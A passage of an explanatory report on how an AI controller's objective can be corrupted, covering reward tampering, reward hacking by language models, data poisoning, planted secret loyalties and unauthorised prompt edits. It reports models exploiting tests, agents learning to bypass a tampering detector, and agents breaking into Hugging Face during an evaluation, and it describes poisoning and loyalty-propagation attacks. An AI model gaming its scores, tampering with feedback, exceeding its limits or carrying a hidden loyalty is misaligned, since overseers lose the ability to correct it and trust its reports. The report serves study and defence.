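A finite time can still be long. For ten plans that the controller can switch between freely, the formula in the proof gives an upper limit of 400,000 weeks, mainly because the agent in the proof moves at random. A controller that stayed with each of three plans until it had received feedback on all ten would need about 29 weeks per plan on average, or less than two years in total. Once an agent can learn the true rewards, the Bayesian failure also disappears, and the agent's average regret falls towards zero.

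Some kinds of feedback meet the conditions more easily than others. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets them only if nothing is corrupt, because each state is evaluated by itself alone. Careful human evaluation can meet them if it takes place somewhere safe, such as a laboratory. A system might also learn what people value from stories, which can describe almost any state from almost anywhere. Watching an expert at work is a borderline case, because the expert's choices mostly concern what to do next. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources.

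All of this assumes that only some of the feedback is corrupted. That is plausible for a faulty sensor but not for a shared prejudice. If everyone the board asks believes that farmers exaggerate, they will rate plan 6 well whichever plan is in force, and a majority vote will confirm the mistake.

### Choosing at random among good plans

When there is no second source of feedback, quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, can limit the damage. The controller picks at random from all the plans whose score is at least some threshold δ, rather than running the plan with the highest score. If only a few of these plans are corrupt, it will probably pick one that isn't.

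The guarantee needs the easy environment described above, including its supply of good states: a fraction of at least 1 − δ of all states must reach the threshold. If there are N states, at least (1 − δ)N of them qualify. In the worst case q of these are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, while the others have a true reward of at least δ. The controller's expected true reward per step is then at least

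δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N))

This is highest when δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives the bound:

long-run regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

Suppose there are 1,000 plans, one of them corrupt. The best threshold is about 0.968, and at least 32 plans reach it, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is about 3% at most. The regret is at most 0.06 a week, whereas a controller that always took the highest score could have a regret close to 1. The bound becomes much weaker as the share of corrupt plans grows. With two corrupt plans out of ten, it rises to 0.69.

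Everitt and colleagues compared a standard learner with a quantilising agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. When the grid also had four good tiles worth 0.9 each, the standard learner got an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of only 0.01. The quantilising agent, with a threshold of 0.8, got nearly the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, although this varied a lot between runs. With only one good tile, the assumption behind the quantilising agent's guarantee no longer held, and its true reward fell to 0.05.

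Quantilisation is therefore a defence against rare corruption. It would do little in the drought, where all 100 districts have a motive to exaggerate. It also deliberately gives up the best plans, which a board that could trust its scores would have no reason to do. It is also hard to apply where an agent has to keep moving between states to earn reward, because the general version would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy, which is impractical.

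### When the controller can change its own reward

The 2017 model treats the corruption function as fixed. An agent may find a corrupt state and stay there, but it can't corrupt an uncorrupted state. A capable controller might be able to do so, for example by editing the software that calculates its score.

In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues studied which designs remove the incentive to do this. In their example, another game on a grid, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards it for bringing rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays perfectly sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

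One remedy is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by the reward function that it has now. It then gains nothing by rewriting the function to pay more, because the old function still does the judging. What happens to the user's correction depends on how the agent plans:

- If the agent takes into account that a correction will change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.
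- If it plans as though it will always follow today's function, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

The agent that plans for future corrections protects its objective better against accidents, but it also protects a mistaken objective from being corrected. A water board that expects to make mistakes therefore needs the agent that doesn't take future corrections into account when it plans.

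The guarantee for the agent that ignores corrections requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's own actions, and that it reward the state of the world rather than the agent's future reward function. If the districts could read the controller's scoring rule and cooperated more when they liked it, the first condition would fail. The controller would have a reason to change the rule even if it judged the results by the old one.

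An agent could also leave the reward function alone and feed it false readings. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's estimate of the world instead of directly from its sensors. An agent that covers a water gauge still has an estimate of the water level, so it doesn't gain from the false reading. For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the agent's estimate correctly, and the agent must sometimes get observations that reveal whether it is doing its task. The first requirement is hard to meet with today's models because they are poorly understood.

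### Learning that the controller can rig

Protecting a fixed reward function is not enough if the controller is still learning what its objective should be. It might steer the learning towards an objective that is easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker would bring a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother, and so chooses its own objective while appearing to learn it. A water controller could do the same if it can choose which of the board's committees to consult.

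Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which objective it will learn on average. Such a process can make an agent act against every objective it might have. Suppose a child learns which career to want by asking a parent. Its mother would say banker, which is worth 10 points, and its father would say doctor, which is worth 1. Asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either career, so a child who already wanted to be a banker or a doctor would do better to ask the father. But the child who is still learning asks its mother, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor.

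It can also make an agent avoid learning. In one of their simulations, the agent could predict with certainty that both parents would say "doctor", but its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asked a parent. The agent avoided both parents and went directly to the banker's money, with an expected reward of 4.9 by its own calculation. Judged by the parents' answer, its reward was −0.1.

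Removing the average effect still leaves some problems. For example, suppose an agent will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and will get a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. A reward for white winning is as likely as before, so the process meets the formal definition of unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

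The stronger property is that the agent cannot influence the learning at all. Its objective depends only on facts about the world that it cannot change, and its actions can only help it to discover them. Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can give any learning process this property by using a hypothetical. For example, the board could tell the controller to pursue the objective that the board would have set if the controller had never been switched on. The controller would then gain nothing by persuading the real board, because its objective would depend on what the board would have chosen without any contact with it.

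Basing the objective on what an imaginary board would have adopted takes away some of people's ability to correct the controller. If the real board learns from a drought and changes its mind, the controller may ignore the new objective because the imaginary board would not have adopted it. The designers must also define the hypothetical precisely in advance, and the controller must be able to predict what would have happened in it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A board therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about a controller that manipulates it or one that ignores its corrections.

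An agent has an incentive to learn faster even if nobody can influence its learning process. Everitt and colleagues point out that it might forcefully interrogate its user to find out what the user wants.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied decoupled feedback to an agent that can tamper with its feedback. A supervisor scores an action on its overall merit, including its long-term effects. At every step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

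Suppose the water controller can either run the valves as planned or interfere with the scoring system. The board gives the first action an approval score of 1 and the second 0, but interference adds 10 points to any score that arrives that week. If the board always scores the action the controller takes, running the valves earns 1 and interference earns 10, so the controller learns to interfere.

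With decoupled approval, the bonus no longer favours either action. In a week when the controller interferes, a question about the valves earns 11 and a question about interference earns 10. In any other week, the scores are 1 and 0. Running the valves always scores 1 more than interfering, so the controller learns to run them, even though the board has never noticed the interference.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The feedback passes through movable blocks, which the agent can push or throw to change its score. The table shows results for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and three others.

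| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The return is the reward the agent earned under the true rule. The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental, and decoupled approval did no worse. Much of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that maximises immediate approval has no reason to plan ahead for chances to tamper, although it may still tamper if it comes across one. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling approval reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Penalising the tampering found by a trained detector did not solve the problem, because the agent eventually learned to bypass the detector.

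The supervisor in this experiment was a program that had learned from the true rewards, so its approval was far more reliable than a person's would be. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions the agent never took, which may be harder than judging results.

More importantly, the guarantee assumes that tampering changes every answer by the same amount, whatever the question. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. Persuasion violates it, because a controller that talks the board into liking plan 6 raises approval of that plan alone. Asking about plan 6 in a different week would not undo that. The researchers suspect that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

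### Language models that pursue their scores

All of these theories assume an agent that is good at maximising its observed reward. By 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to train language models on many programming tasks, scoring the answers with automatic tests, and some models had begun to exploit the tests.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's model o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% on a larger and more varied set. A likely reason for the difference is that the model could see how the scoring worked in the first set. Misunderstanding of the user's intent is a poor explanation for the exploits, because o3 answered no all ten times METR asked whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted.

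*ImpossibleBench*, another benchmark from 2025, removes most of the doubt about what counts as an exploit. It changes programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. Leading models often passed these tests, even though a model that follows the instructions must fail them. Every pass therefore shows that the model put the score ahead of the instructions.

Training on flawed scores may also have wider effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to exploit tests, then trained it on real programming tasks they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to exploit them and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable,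 it still exploited them, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Because the researchers had taught the model about the exploits beforehand, the experiment is better evidence of what such training can cause than of how often it happens.

In the most serious case so far, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 went beyond its intended limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main apparent motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. It is not yet clear whether their training had rewarded such behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of AI incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned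 fixes would address the cause.

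## How can training give a controller a hidden loyalty, and can it be found?

A badly designed score can accidentally teach a controller to misbehave, and an attacker who can add to the training data can do the same on purpose. The attacked controller may then do its job worse, misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, or secretly serve someone other than its overseers. Researchers have often produced the first two effects in the laboratory, but so far they have produced only a limited kind of secret loyalty. There seems to be no confirmed case of a deliberately planted loyalty outside the laboratory.

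### How poisoned data changes a model

During pre-training, the training algorithm adjusts a model's weights based only on how well the model predicted the next token (a word or part of a word). It doesn't take into account whether a text is true or who wrote it, so a planted document changes the weights in the same way as a genuine one.

Planted documents have less effect when more honest text covers the same subject. Suppose the water controller learns from 10,000 honest records in which District 7 needs 10 units a week, and 250 false ones in which it needs 20. If it averages them, it estimates 10.24 units. With 100,000 honest records and the same 250 false ones, the estimate falls to 10.02.

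Now suppose the 250 false records train the controller to react in a particular way to an odd phrase in a report. No honest record contains the phrase, so every example of it in the training data shows the same reaction, however many honest records there are. A neural network is more complicated than a table of averages, but this helps to explain why a backdoor can need so little data.

| Result of poisoning | When it appears | Example in the water system |
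|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance | All the time | The controller underestimates leaks from old pipes |
| Backdoor | Only when the trigger is present | A certain phrase in a district's report doubles that district's share |
| Secret loyalty | When the controller can help the person it serves | The controller keeps water from farms that a landowner wants to buy cheaply |

A loyalty can also have a trigger, and then the controller behaves normally until it meets the trigger.

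### What experiments have planted

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, was then the largest experiment on poisoned pre-training data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the training data they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce random text after a trigger phrase.

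At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models that would be 260 million tokens, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

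However, nonsense is about the easiest behaviour to plant, because the model needs to learn only one association and its output doesn't have to suit the situation. Operators would also notice at once if their controller produced it. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate test, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

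False facts in training data can do harm without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors but did as well as clean models on the usual medical tests. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives the increase in harmful answers as 4.8%. This effect is small compared with that of a working backdoor, perhaps because the models were also trained on plenty of sound medical text.

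Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about a fifth of its alarms were false. A water board could similarly check physical claims, such as how much water a canal can carry, but it would have no database for checking whether an allocation favours a landowner.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour and tracked it through post-training. Their models became agents that type commands into a computer. When a trigger appeared, a poisoned agent could run a command that gave the attacker control of the user's machine. The poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training data, and all later training data was clean. The researchers tried two triggers.

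| Model size (weights) | Success with the stronger trigger | Success with the weaker trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, an attack succeeded on a prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the 92.7% could result from a chance of only about 8% per attempt. Even 8% would be far too high for a controller that reads 100 reports a week. Without the trigger the agents almost never produced the command, and they performed about as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

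The attack became much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce nonsense, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from the weaker trigger and a single training run. The increase with model size is worrying, but the largest model was tiny by current standards, and Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether the trend continues. The planted behaviour was also a fixed command, and it is still unknown whether poisoned pre-training data can plant behaviour that adapts to the situation.

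Later training sometimes disables a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The trigger stopped working after the models were trained on clean examples of human preferences. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same collection, yet their backdoor survived. This is probably because these preferences are about how to answer harmful requests, so they contradict a habit of obeying such requests but have little to do with which command an agent should run. Clean training is therefore more reliable if it covers the planted behaviour, but developers may not know what that behaviour is.

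### From a fixed behaviour to a goal

An attacker who plants a backdoor decides in advance what the model will do. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an attacker who plants a loyalty specifies only whose interests the model should advance, and the model has to work out how. The water controller would need to represent internally the landowner and what benefits him, and to recognise which decisions could help him and which of those the board would notice.

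This probably takes much more data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to serve one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme action that would help him, but only if the users already held extreme views. At every size, this behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to produce it, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

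Training the loyalty used about 60,000 conversations. With the same method, a fixed backdoor, in which a set phrase produced a set sentence, needed fewer than 900. The loyalty was still far simpler than a goal that a controller could pursue through every decision about water, and nobody has shown how much data it would take to train such a goal.

In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This loosely resembles a hidden loyalty, though it may have been unintended, as xAI said. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, cites behaviour like this in a deployed model as one reason to take the threat seriously. But users could see Grok's searches, so the case is weak evidence that a deployed model can keep a loyalty hidden.

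### How a loyalty could outlive the model

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, describes three attacks as the most worrying:

- a loyalty that needs no password, so that the model pursues its hidden goal all the time
- a loyalty that a password switches on
- a password that switches off a model's safeguards, so that it obeys whatever instructions follow.

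Forethought is much less worried about the password that removes safeguards than about either loyalty, but thinks the password may be much harder to defend against. An insider could use a model without safeguards to help plant a loyalty in a later model.

In Forethought's view, these attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A loyalty could then spread in four steps:

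1. An attacker plants the loyalty in a model that a company uses to develop AI.
2. The company gives this model most of the work on its successor, such as choosing data, writing training code and testing the result.
3. The model alters the work so that the successor has the same loyalty.
4. Each new model does the same, until all the company's most capable systems serve the attacker.

A water board could not then solve the problem by buying a new controller, because a disloyal model might have helped build that one too.

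The need to pass on the loyalty also gives defenders repeated chances to find it. If auditors have a 50% chance of finding it each time the company replaces its model, the loyalty has a 3% chance of surviving five replacements. If the auditors' chance is 10%, that rises to 59%. These figures assume that the audits stay equally good, but *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* warns that the models used for monitoring may also be compromised. Detection could then become less likely with each replacement.

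The same essay recommends watching the development process especially closely. A disloyal model could favour its principal, the person or organisation it serves, in many everyday decisions. But to influence a successor, it has to affect the successor's data, weights, development or instructions, and a company can restrict access to all of these.

### What the attacker needs

For a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe, three conditions have to hold at the same time.

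Training can have side effects, so an attacker may not get the loyalty they wanted. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained models to write insecure code, and the models also began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions. An attacker who wants a controller to favour one landowner might get one that favours all large landowners, which would be easier to notice. This may not be much of an obstacle, since Lamerton and Roger's models seldom confused their politician with another.

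The model must also be able to conceal the loyalty. A human spy can think in private and meet accomplices, but a developer can record everything a model writes, including its reasoning, and try to monitor every channel it could use. This monitoring may stop working if models become much more capable than the people and systems that monitor them.

Finally, the model must have enough ability and access to serve the attacker's goal. It might have these if it could do AI research by itself, persuade people far better than any human can, or control many machines. This condition makes a centralised controller an attractive target, because it has already been given power that a disloyal chatbot would still have to gain. The water board's controller, for example, already operates the valves.

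### Advantages for defenders

A planted loyalty is in some ways easier to defend against than a harmful goal that arises by accident, because someone planted it for someone's benefit.

Auditors can therefore test for loyalty to particular beneficiaries. With 25 principals that a model might serve, 100 situations in which the loyalty might appear, and 20 test conversations for each combination, an audit would take 50,000 conversations, which is expensive but possible. Adding 2,000 insiders at AI companies to the list would raise the total to about 4 million. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately long list, so auditors would have to start with the most likely suspects.

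Defenders can also plant loyalties in their own models and study the traces these leave. An attacker probably needs a way to test whether the loyalty he planted works, and defenders might discover the same test. If he uses an automated AI researcher to do the work, he has to tell it what he wants, and the company can log what people ask its systems to do. Logging helps only if the attacker cannot avoid or delete the logs, and senior staff might be able to do both.

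Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their poisoned documents before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. Identifying an attacker may also stop them from trying again. A company can dismiss an engineer and the police can arrest them, but this would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

Models from different companies could also check one another. An insider at one company has probably not corrupted its competitors' models, so a disagreement between models might reveal a hidden loyalty. Models are more likely to share accidental faults, because companies train them in similar ways. But poisoned web pages weaken this defence, since several companies may collect the same pages. The defence would also fail if one company moved so far ahead that no other company's model could check its model's work.

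### Searching for a planted loyalty

Developers can screen training data before using it. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random sets of 100 training samples for how concerning they were. The table shows how many sets received the highest rating.

| Share of training data poisoned | Samples with the highest rating | How many of these were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
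| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even one poisoned sample would be enough to start an investigation. But 100 random samples from the most heavily poisoned data should contain about 12 poisoned ones, so fewer than half of those probably received the highest rating. These counts are also very small.

Pre-training data are harder to screen. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, only about one document in 600,000 was poisoned, if the clean documents were of similar length. A random set of 100 would almost certainly contain none, so the developer would have to screen everything. Throwing away some harmless pages does little damage, but missing poisoned ones matters more. If the attacker planted 2,500 documents, a filter that catches 90% of them still leaves 250. Filtering should work better against a loyalty than against a simple backdoor, because a loyalty seems to need much more poisoned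 data.

However, the data may not look suspicious. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes *Phantom Transfer* (2026), an experiment in which a preference for the United Kingdom passed from one model to another through training text that contained no explicit reference to the country. Naming the UK as a favourite country is much simpler than working secretly for its government, and nobody knows whether a complex loyalty could spread in the same way.

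Developers can also test how the finished model behaves. Forethought guessed in January 2026 that such tests could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but audits that examined only behaviour have since missed narrow loyalties.

Confirming a suspected loyalty is easier than finding an unknown one. Lamerton and Roger tested models with auditors who already knew whom the model served and when the loyalty appeared. The tests indicated loyalty to the right politician 18% of the time, and to each of four others 4% to 8% of the time. The comparison is necessary because even untouched models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

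Inspecting a model's internals looks more promising. While a model processes text, its units produce numbers, called activations. A linear probe combines them into a single score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and investigators choose the numbers w₁ to wₙ so that the score separates two kinds of example. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on models whose backdoors had survived safety training. Given one case in which a model was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, the probe scored the first higher over 99% of the time. They built the probe without using examples of the planted misbehaviour.

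The probe works when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to approving one before deployment. Lamerton and Roger point out that it may not work on models trained specifically to deceive. They did not inspect the internals of their own models, but they encourage others to do so. Forethought still lists it as an open question whether someone without the password can find a password-triggered loyalty by inspecting the model.

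In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether inspection could find a planted goal. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored it, then asked teams of investigators to find out what was wrong. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden goal. The methods that worked included searching the data and breaking down the model's activations into features that people can interpret. The result is encouraging, but the goal did not involve loyalty to anybody, and the teams knew there was something to find. A water board would also need its supplier to hand over the weights and the data.

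A model with a hidden loyalty might be detectable even when it does nothing for its principal, because it would still have to determine whether to act. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests looking for traces of that decision in the model's written reasoning, its activations and the probabilities of actions it did not take, but this is still a research proposal.

If none of these methods finds a backdoor, overseers can still limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because the agent has to issue a command whatever the trigger is. A water board could require a person to approve any large change to a valve. That might stop one drastic order, but a controller loyal to the landowner could still favour him through small changes that nobody has to approve.

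### Protecting the training process

Because audits can miss a hidden loyalty, defenders also want to know exactly how a model was made. Forethought compares three levels of protection. At the lowest, a company only audits the finished model. At the next, it also ensures that nobody can replace the audited model or change its instructions. The highest level adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data.

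Forethought suspects that leading AI companies are still at the lowest level. An insider there could replace the audited model with a disloyal one, so he may not need to poison any data. Forethought expects companies to have better records by the time the danger becomes catastrophic, partly because AI could speed up the engineering. If that AI is already disloyal, it might be building the system meant to expose it.

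Signatures can reveal later changes to data and weights. A hash function turns a file into a short code. If anyone alters a single character, the code changes, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The developer signs the code with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The water board can then confirm that the weights in its control room are the ones the developer approved, but not that they are sound, because the developer may have unknowingly signed a poisoned model.

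Signing is well established for ordinary software, and the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing AI models in 2025. Training data are harder to protect because most web pages have no signature, but a hash can show whether a page has changed since someone checked it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) recommends hashes because some datasets are lists of links to content that can change.

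Logs record what happened during training: who added data, who changed the code and when. To make tampering visible, each entry can include the hash of the previous one:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters the third entry, its hash changes, and so do all the hashes after it. A board that keeps its own copy of the latest hash can detect this. The technique is mature, but it cannot show that a log is complete. If an engineer adds data without going through the recorded system, every hash will still be correct. The main difficulty is closing all such gaps in a training system that thousands of people and programs use.

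Proofs of training are meant to close that gap by connecting the data to the weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) introduced a scheme in which the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that it produces nearly the same weights. If the developer divides the training into 1,000 intervals and falsifies one, an inspector who repeats 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If the developer falsifies 100, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. Both figures assume that the inspector recognises any false interval he repeats.

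That is difficult because different chips round numbers differently, so even honest training doesn't repeat exactly. The inspector must allow some difference, and the effect of a small amount of poisoned data might fall within it. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes weaknesses in this kind of check. Cryptographic proofs can avoid repeating the training, but they are far too slow for large language models. Even a perfect proof would establish only which data produced the weights. Someone would still have to decide whether the data were harmless, though investigators could search them again when better methods became available.

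Companies can also require several people to approve any change to the data, code or weights. Suppose three out of five reviewers must agree, and each has a 5% chance of working for an attacker. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least three reviewers work for the attacker is about 0.1%. Banks and software companies have long used such rules, which can show that no single person made a change through the official route, but not that the reviewers understood it. Nobody can read millions of documents before approving them. The reviewers may also not be independent if one executive can dismiss all five or order the engineers to go around them.

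## Who can change the objective of a controller already in service?

Part of a controller's objective is usually a written text, and anyone who can change that text can redirect the controller without retraining it, even if the company has guarded every step of training. In the water system, someone could edit the instructions or change what a word in them means. To make the change lawful, they could take over the board's procedure for amending the instructions.

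The real cases involve a chatbot and an AI minister that doesn't yet award any contracts. They are good evidence of who can change an AI system's objective, but weak evidence of what such a change would do in a working controller.

### Editing the instructions

The water controller rereads its system prompt each week, so an edit on Monday affects the next allocation. An engineer who checks the signature on the weights won't detect the edit, because it doesn't change the weights.

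Several groups may be able to change the objective. The board's staff keep its text, the supplier's engineers maintain the program that assembles that text, and the model's developer may add its own instructions.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began to insert claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its policies and bypassed its review process, but didn't say who was responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

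This was at least the second such edit that year. In February, users had found an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval. In both cases, the only public evidence that the edit was unauthorised is the company's own statement.

Users noticed the May edit because it produced plainly irrelevant answers, such as a reply about South Africa to a question about baseball. An instruction to give District 7 slightly more water than its share would be harder to notice because it would produce no such answers.

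The discovery in July that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views is a different kind of case. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the visible record of its work showed a search for Musk's posts. He found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do this. xAI said that when users asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that it had none and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company then added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of either.

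If that explanation is right, nobody had edited the objective, but the repair was an edit to the instructions. A ban on all edits would have prevented the incidents in February and May, but also the repair in July.

### Redefining a measured term

Someone can also change a controller's objective without changing its instructions, by redefining a term the instructions use. Suppose the board has told the controller to leave as few districts as possible in shortage, and a separate document defines shortage as less than 50 litres a person a day. In a dry month, 20 districts fall below 50 litres, and 5 of those fall below 30. If an official lowers the threshold to 30, the number of districts recorded as in shortage drops from 20 to 5, although nobody has received any more water.

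The controller then starts to act on the new definition. If each of the 20 districts has 10,000 people, and 5 districts receive 25 litres a person while the other 15 receive 40, the controller can take 10 litres a person from the 15 without putting any of them below the new 30-litre threshold. It needs only a sixth of that water to bring the other 5 up to the threshold.

| | Old line | New line, same water | New line, after the controller reacts |
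|---|---|---|---|
| Districts in recorded shortage | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Districts below 50 litres a person | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Water for these 20 districts, litres a day | 7.25 million | 7.25 million | 6 million |

The 20 districts together receive 1.25 million litres a day less than before, even though the shortage is recorded as over. The controller can send the difference to someone else.

An official who wants to change the minimum water allowance can usually find a respectable reason. United Nations guidance puts basic needs at 50 to 100 litres per person per day, while humanitarian agencies plan for a minimum of 15 in emergencies, so 30 might pass for a reasonable compromise.

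A dispute over Argentina's growth figures shows how much can depend on how a measure is defined. Argentina had issued securities that paid investors when its economic growth passed a set threshold. In 2014 it changed the base year for its figures from 1993 to 2004. On the new base, growth for 2013 was about 3%, just below the threshold, and Argentina paid nothing for that year. Investors sued, and in 2023 the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay them about €1.3 billion. There was a sound statistical case for a new base year, since the old prices were two decades out of date. Asking whether a new measure is defensible is therefore not enough to tell whether the change was corrupt.

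The water board could reduce the risk by treating definitions as part of the objective, so that changing one requires the same vote as changing the instructions. It could also require the controller to report results under both the old and the new definition for a year. Anyone who saw "5" next to "20" would know that the improvement came from the new definition.

### Capturing the amendment procedure

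A patient attacker can change the controller's objective without breaking any rules. Suppose the board has nine members and needs six votes to change the objective, but only five to change its own rules of procedure. Five members who want to favour District 7 can first lower the requirement from six votes to five, then rewrite the objective. Both votes are lawful and correctly logged. They might instead call the vote while their opponents are away, or declare an emergency that suspends the usual procedure.

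A well-known political example is Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority. The government had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and the Reichstag changed how it counted absent members so that a boycott could not prevent a quorum. The act passed by 444 votes to 94.

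If corruption means a change that the legitimate overseers would reject, the definition is hard to apply when someone has captured the overseers' office, because the people who now hold it approve of the change. An auditor would have to examine how they came to hold the office, and cannot learn this from the controller's records.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella is the closest a government has come to giving an AI system authority over a state function. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on Albania's public services website, and on 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced its appointment as a minister. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess every bid for public contracts independently, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) explains that a presidential decree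 had authorised Rama to create the virtual ministry.

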